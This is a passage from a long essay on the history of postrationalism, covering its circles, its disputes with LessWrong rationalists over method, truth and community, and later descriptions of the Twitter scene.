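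Keer ended by saying she hoped she had at least conveyed that there was a lot there. A reader called Jeff A. replied, "A data point: You didn't." Keer admired Chapman but did not want the postrationalist label, which suggested to her that people had given up on careful reasoning.

### How the circles joined

Before the relaunch of LessWrong, Worley helped start Map and Territory, a shared publication on the blogging site Medium, with Ocean, Plotz, Ben Hoffman, Duncan Sabien and Anders Huitfeldt. Three people from his story of the reading circle were publishing together at the time, so some of the links do not depend on his memory. The founders named the publication after the LessWrong saying, invited any rationalist blogger to join, and presented the work as part of rationality.

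On Ribbonfarm in February 2015, Perry called Will Newsome her "colleague", which links the blog to one of the two LessWrong users who may have coined "postrationality". Later, when she was a contributing editor, she assumed in *Ritual Epistemology* that her readers had probably heard of the rationalist community, and teased it for its "almost fanatical devotion to Bayes' rule". Rationalists showed less interest in Ribbonfarm, which few of those in the 2016 survey had heard of.

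In *Gnostic Rationality*, Worley described his own writing and that of Chapman, Simler and Perry as "what we've lately been calling 'metarationality'". A critical commenter called PDV told him that "you, Chapman, and your whole crowd" were dangerously confused, and gave "postrationalist" as one of the crowd's names for itself. PDV was surprised that Worley had included Simler, having seen none of these ideas in Simler's work.

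The pseudonymous Twitter user eigenrobot later drew up a syllabus of what postrationalists had read. It opens with the claim that postrationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist", followed by a "Core Canon" that begins with "What Is Ritual?" and then Chapman's bridge essay. eigenrobot ranks Perry as the most important postrationalist writer and Chapman as second, and says the group used the bridge essay's vocabulary throughout its conversations. The canon also includes Robin Hanson and the blog Slate Star Codex, though neither Hanson nor the blog's author was a postrationalist. An essay on doxa, episteme and gnosis, the Greek distinction that Worley had used, appears further down.

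An anonymous critic argued in *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) that there was "no core canon", only a loose association of cliques. This conflicts less with eigenrobot's syllabus than it seems to, since eigenrobot compiled the syllabus after the fact and calls it one minor postrationalist's view. The syllabus is good evidence that Perry and Chapman shared readers on Twitter, but much weaker evidence that everybody who used the label had read them.

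### Twitter and the fragmentation

Worley says the Berkeley circle stopped meeting because people got on with their lives and no longer found the questions pressing. He, Ocean and Smith kept writing, by then as part of a larger crowd around Ribbonfarm that talked mainly on Twitter. He gives no dates for the move. *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) supports the general picture. It describes a scene as attached to Twitter as the rationalists had been to blogs, where people also talked in private group chats and Twitter's recommendations introduced postrationalists to older rationalists.

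Worley thinks this larger scene grew too big to hold together and attracted the wrong people. His second point draws on Chapman's *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths*, which adapts Rao's theory of the office to subcultures. In Chapman's account, a few creators make something new and fanatics gather to support them. He calls both groups geeks. If the new thing is fun enough, it also attracts "mops", members of the public who want a good time and contribute little. Chapman guesses that six mops to every geek is ideal and that more than ten wears the fanatics out. The mops also prefer a milder version of the new thing, and some creators provide it. Then sociopaths turn up, imitate the creators, make money from the mops and leave when the scene is no longer cool.

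Worley says that mops and sociopaths "kind of diluted the community", but he names nobody, describes no particular takeover, and wonders whether talk of "grifters" is ungenerous. Early members of any group would like this explanation, since it makes them the geeks. Chapman says that there is no fact of the matter about who is a mop, and that only geeks see the process as a problem. Alexander, in *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, calls Chapman's essay a classic but has seen few sociopath takeovers. In his experience, good people gradually cooperate less and then turn on each other, each convinced that they represent the true spirit of the movement. In Worley's own account of Berkeley, a group of friends simply finished talking about what they had wanted to talk about, which is less dramatic than either theory and perhaps more believable.

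The Twitter scene later became jokingly known as "this part of Twitter", or TPOT. In 2023, The New Atlantis treated TPOT as another name for the postrationalists.

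## What separated postrationalists from rationalists

Riley had called the difference one of attitude, but most people who later argued about it wanted a more definite distinction. Postrationalists usually said that they had kept what rationality taught them and gone further. Their critics replied that rationalists already did whatever was good in postrationality, or that postrationalists had mainly wanted to spend time with different people.

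### A further stage of thinking

Asked for postrationality's defining feature in the questions after *A Short History of Postrationality*, Worley answered "integration", by which he meant making reasoning part of how one lives. He thought rationalists needed this because the typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist". Logical positivists in the first half of the twentieth century held that a statement has meaning only if logic or observation can show whether it is true. Worley used the term more loosely, for the hope of building a complete account of the world from first principles. He said many rationalists reject that hope when asked but act as if it were sound. This charge is hard for a rationalist to rebut because Worley expects them to deny it, and he admitted that he sometimes ends up "psychologizing people".

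Worley had made a more careful case on the relaunched LessWrong, in *Outline of Metarationality*. People need a test to sort true beliefs from false ones. To know that the test works, they have to check it against beliefs they already know to be true, but they cannot identify those beliefs without a test. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Worley concludes that people must choose their test by its usefulness for some purpose rather than by truth. Rationalist methods usually win by that standard because they make good predictions, but a compelling story may sometimes do more to bring about the world people want.

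One commenter pointed out that this replaces a hard question with another just as hard, because whether a belief is useful depends on what happens when people hold it, which is a fact about the world. Worley conceded that truth matters so much to almost any purpose that it tends to dominate. When another commenter asked what he disputed in Yudkowsky's own essay on circular justification, he answered, "None especially I think". He suggested that a caricature rationalist accepts the unavoidable guess and says "great, now we can get on to other things", while a caricature postrationalist says "good enough for the moment". The two differ in how much the doubt bothers them, which is close to what Riley had said.

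A more hostile critic granted that nobody can be certain of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, but argued that this doubt matters little. If someone is 99.9% sure of the rule, the critic reasoned, the remaining doubt weakens the case against choosing beliefs for their story by about a thousandth. Worley thought such critics mistook his position for relativism.

The most common objection was that anything that works is already rationality, since Yudkowsky had described rationality as winning. In the January 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one participant wrote that any valid criticism of rationality becomes part of it, and added, "We are Borg. Resistance is futile." Another replied that "rationality" meant both whatever wins and a particular system for winning, built from probability theory, decision theory and research on biases. Postrationalists wanted to pursue winning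 without limiting themselves to that system. Worley gave much the same answer in his talk, saying that rationalists' practice falls short of the principle. The 2017 exchange shows that he did not think of this defence only in hindsight.

One participant in the same discussion took vitamin D according to a calculation, but decided whether to take magnesium by looking at the bottle and noticing how their body responded. They doubted that a single Bayesian model could replace this kind of judgment. An opponent replied that a model can include any number of conflicting perspectives, and gave the example of predicting rain from weather records, a television forecast and the entrails of an animal.

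Suppose the weather records put the chance of rain at 20%, the television forecast at 70% and the entrails at 50%, and the forecaster gives them weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The combined chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.53. If it rains, each source's new weight is its share of that total, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance which perspective is right. The weight of the television forecast rises to 0.42 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.79, while that of the weather records falls to about 0.11 and that of the entrails barely changes.

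The magnesium taker thought it was probably a mistake to replace the brain's own pattern-matching with such a simple rule. They also said the method cannot invent the categories it uses, citing Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must discover what distinguishes one set of pictures from another. But the opponent had already agreed that the parts of such a model come from intuition. By then the two largely agreed about how people think and were arguing over how much of it to call Bayesian.

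In the comments under Worley's outline, one reader accepted that the two theories of knowledge differed but could not think of any action that needed the postrationalist one, because ordinary rationalist reasoning justified every example just as well. The reader added that a theoretical dispute with no practical consequences is just the sort of thing groups use to tell members from outsiders. The best practical case from a sympathiser in the thread was that trying to doubt even Occam's razor helped people notice beliefs they held almost as firmly with far less reason, such as the belief that their preferred system of government is best. The exercise had not turned up a better rule than the razor.

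Worley's own example of a practical consequence is artificial intelligence. A reader of his talk compared the failure of positivism to Gödel's proof that mathematics is incomplete, which is important but makes no difference to school mathematics. Worley replied that positivism's failure matters a lot to anyone trying to prove that an AI is aligned with human flourishing. People can leave concepts like flourishing vague because they share assumptions that fill the gaps, and an AI may not share them. This answers the objection, but AI is an odd subject on which to fault rationalists, since Yudkowsky was worrying about it before LessWrong existed.

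### A promise that failed

*Why I'm Not A Postrat*, dated 11 December 2021, explains postrationality as a response to disappointment. Its header credits anonymous contributors, but the author introduces a tweet by John David Pressman with "as I've written before", so Pressman almost certainly wrote it. The draft is unfinished, with a placeholder in its discussion of Buddhism.

Pressman thinks LessWrong made two promises and kept neither. One was "systematic winning". In a letter to the New York group in about 2011, Yudkowsky hoped members would "invent and test systematic methods for making people awesome", while admitting that the Sequences contained little about everyday benefits. His standard illustration of winning was Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains a million dollars, but only if the predictor foresaw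 that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. Many philosophers would take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, but Yudkowsky would take only the second because people who do so end up rich.

Pressman draws the awkward conclusion that if an apparently irrational choice is right because it helps someone win, an irrational belief might be right for the same reason. He quotes the writer Sonya Mann, who argues that true beliefs benefit people only on subjects where they act on those beliefs and suffer for their mistakes. On every other subject, in her view, fashionable beliefs benefit them more, so someone who believes the facts about everything will lose to someone who knows when to follow fashion.

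Pressman adds that nobody can keep winning a competition by method, because rivals copy the method. A performance that won an Olympic title in the 1950s would not qualify for the Games today. This argument is good for competitions but weaker for self-improvement. Pressman himself notes that muscles don't get harder to train as people learn how to train them, so somebody who only wants to be fit can still use a system.

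The other promise was "raising the sanity waterline", Yudkowsky's phrase for spreading habits of thought that superstition could not survive. Pressman blames its failure on social media, which rewarded outrage and punished clear thinking, and on the discovery that many published scientific findings do not replicate. As an example, he cites an essay by Alexander about the psychologist Daryl Bem, who combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and found strong statistical evidence for psychic powers. Teaching people to respect careful methods may not make them much saner if those methods can support such a conclusion.

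Pressman still refuses to join the postrationalists, because he thinks they move from modest claims to wild ones. He agrees that nobody has a formula for thinking well, but says it does not follow that all knowledge is local or that there are no universal laws. His counterexample is a law of information theory that no method can shorten every possible message without losing information. There are 256 different strings of eight binary digits, but only 255 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least two of the originals would have to share an abbreviation, and nobody could tell which was meant. The same argument works for strings of any length. Pressman writes that a reader who denies the power of such general knowledge is "not 'metarational'" but "a romantic".

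He also cites a later debate in which Yudkowsky told Chapman that looking for laws and choosing among tools were both useful, depending on the situation. Yudkowsky wrote that thermodynamics still holds during a game of tennis, even though that is a bad time to think about it. Chapman's admirers could accept most of what Yudkowsky said.

Others thought the rationalist project had done harm as well as fallen short. In January 2021 Qiaochu Yuan, who regarded the community around LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR as an unhealthy cult, tweeted that the esoteric meaning of "postrationalist" was someone "recovering from the totalizing memes in the rationalist ecosystem". Pressman disliked talk of recovery because it suggests people would be better off forgetting bad news that may be true.

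Disappointment explains why people left better than it shows that they found something superior, and Worley had no measurements to settle the second point.

### Which rationalism they opposed

Some of the quarrel may have come from different meanings of the word "rationalist". A LessWrong commenter proposed that Chapman had been angry at historical rationalism and Yudkowsky at what he called old-school rationality, but that their complaints were much alike. Both said that people expect too much of rigorous definitions and have poor models of how minds work. In this commenter's experience, most self-described postrationalists contrasted themselves with historical rationalists, and sometimes mistook current rationalists for them.

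Someone who knew only Descartes as an example of historical rationalism asked for a modern one and was pointed to *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott. The book describes planners who replaced untidy peasant fields with large farms in rectangular grids. The new farms looked scientific and often produced less food, but they were easier for governments to monitor and tax. Most readers of LessWrong would agree with a postrationalist who objects to that kind of planning.

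Alexander made a similar complaint about outside critics in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017). He imagined an actor improvising the part of a critic who had read nothing about rationalists. The actor says that nobody is perfectly rational, that thinking also takes expertise and intuition, and that people should stay open to art and emotion. Alexander answered that rationalists worried most about these very mistakes. He noted that about 20% of survey respondents over thirty had doctorates, so the community did not despise academic expertise, and that members readily accepted the argument that one should understand an old institution before abolishing it. He still expected rationalists to make new and terrible mistakes.

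Alexander was replying to the economists Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith and the writer Will Wilkinson. He did not name postrationalists, though several of the actor's lines could have come from Riley's post. He also conceded that the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong "had a lot of this". The criticisms of someone who drifted away in 2013 might therefore have been accurate when they left but out of date by the time Alexander wrote.

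Ashley Yakeley, the first reader to comment, said that Alexander had attacked a straw man, and that Wilkinson's real point was that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson on Twitter and that plenty of people did make the weaker criticisms. Another commenter, nelshoy, wanted to distinguish what rationalists do from what they have discussed and know about. That distinction supports Worley's argument, because Worley never claimed that rationalists had not heard of the problem.

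Worley also rejected the idea that the dispute was only about names, though he wrote that he wished it were. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had warned against positivism, but thought the warning was too weak to affect readers from science and engineering, who had absorbed positivism before reading the Sequences. Nobody in the argument offered a count of how many rationalists held positivist views.

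### A group more than a doctrine

Alexander's *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* (2016) offers another way to understand the split, although it never mentions postrationalists. He begins by asking why Sunni and Shia Muslims remain divided over who should have led Muslims fourteen hundred years ago. He compares them with the boys in the Robbers' Cave experiment, whom researchers chose for their similarity and divided into two equal groups at a summer camp. The researchers had planned contests to set the groups against each other, but hostility began almost as soon as the groups learned of each other. One group, the Eagles, later gave up swearing because the other group swore. Alexander thinks it would be silly to conclude that the boys had fallen out over the ethics of swearing.

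He calls such groups tribes, and says they go through four stages:

- **Pre-existing differences.** People already have similar interests and habits of thought. Atheists, for example, tend to be sceptical and nerdy before they lose their faith.
- **A rallying flag.** A belief, event or activity brings these people together and gives them an explicit purpose. For atheists it is not believing in God.
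- **Development.** The group acquires its own jokes, heroes, villains, grievances and customs, which separate it from everyone else.
- **Dissolution.** If those differences are too slight, or members lose interest in the flag, they disperse into the population around them. This stage is optional.

Alexander used the theory to answer people who kept asking what rationalists believed. He defined the community as people who met through reading LessWrong and tend to befriend, work with and date one another. Many were already programmers or mathematicians. The Sequences were their rallying flag, since liking Yudkowsky's blog was a good sign that two people would get along. The community then developed its own jargon, manners and favourite brand of meal replacement. He concluded that communities are "best understood not logically but historically", so members did not have to hold any particular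 belief, which was already roughly how rationalist Tumblr worked.

Postrationalist writers had tastes in common before the group had a name, including an interest in ritual, meditation and the unofficial side of institutions. They later developed a reading list, a habit of teasing rationalists, and a vocabulary drawn from Chapman's bridge essay. Worley's friends eventually stopped meeting, and much of the Twitter crowd merged into TPOT.

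Postrationalism's rallying flag is harder to identify. The Berkeley circle gathered around Kegan's books and a complaint about their friends, while Ribbonfarm's readers came for essays on offices and ritual. Neither group needed the word "postrationality" to find its members. Alexander applied the word to five blogs before their authors had agreed on any common purpose, so if the word was the flag, it was given to people who were not yet one group. Joining was also unusually easy, since Map and Territory was open to any rationalist blogger. Postrationalism looks more like several circles that discovered each other than like the single group in Alexander's stages, which forms around one thing.

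There is better evidence that people wanted some distance from the rationalists. In January 2017 a LessWrong commenter guessed that many had adopted the new label once it was no longer cool to be a rationalist, or after one of the community's online quarrels. The commenter thought such people would want a "Rationality 2.0" that kept the parts they liked and dropped the parts they disliked, and would be drawn to it whether or not it had any content. Worley partly supported this account in the same discussion, writing that he had received plenty of hostility for exploring these ideas, and that some people felt silenced unless they could get far enough from the community to disagree without "intolerable stress".

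The intellectual dispute can still be real, because people who join a group for its company can also be right about the problem of the criterion. Alexander himself regretted that people use religion and politics as rallying flags, since these are also subjects on which somebody may be correct.

A blogger objected in *Cultures, communities, and atomization* (2026) that Alexander's "tribe" mixes up cultures and communities. People with similar dispositions form a culture because they enjoy the same things, while people in a community stick together because they lack alternatives, and may hide their real preferences to stay in good standing. The blogger's communities include the boys at the camp and deaf people who depend on each other for work and conversation. The blogger counts LessWrong rationalists as a culture because they can leave without risking much.

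That seems right for someone who read LessWrong from another city and later preferred Ribbonfarm. It is less convincing for Berkeley, where members shared houses, employers and most of their friends. The blogger overlooks these people in saying that rationalist culture formed entirely online. A separate label may have been useful to them because leaving altogether was hard.

### Descriptions from 2020 onwards

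By 2020 people were joking about whether postrationalists had a position at all. That December, Yudkowsky mocked people who complained that critics had failed to summarise the postrationalist thesis, asking "WHAT thesis" and calling them "way too post to have a shared thesis". A postrationalist, eigenrobot, made a similar joke by writing a syllabus for a movement that supposedly never existed. Pressman disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought three themes covered about 90% of postrationalism: that being irrational can be rational, doubts about universal laws, and a roughly Buddhist dislike of the rationalists' gloom and utilitarianism. He also thought postrationalists kept their views vague on purpose, which would make Yudkowsky's question hard to answer even if it had an answer.

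In The New Atlantis in 2023, Tara Isabella Burton described a turn towards religion and magic. The postrationalists she met were more open than rationalists to ritual, Tarot, meditation and "shadow work", a form of psychological and spiritual self-examination. One of them, Tyler Alterman, had been a director at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency, and came to think rationalists were neglecting intuition as a way of finding things out.

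Burton noticed that her subjects cared more about what spiritual practices did for them than about whether the teachings were true. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic convert who had worked at CFAR, told her that they approached religion as if it were a recreational drug. Worley's outline offers a philosophical justification for this by putting usefulness before truth. But Burton thought the two camps shared a faith in people's power to remake themselves and the world, with the rationalists dreaming of abolishing death and the postrationalists of transforming the self.

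The two groups did not differ completely in religious practice either. Burton had attended a 2018 rationalist gathering that included a talk on Tarot, and a rationalist winter ceremony in New York where people put out candles one by one to represent the end of superstition. Her portrait of the postrationalists comes from interviews in 2023, some with people who had come from effective altruism, so it is a better guide to the later Twitter scene than to the five blogs on Alexander's map. Still, Riley's 2014 list already included ritual, magick and spirituality, which are easier to recognise in Burton's subjects than any shared theory of knowledge.
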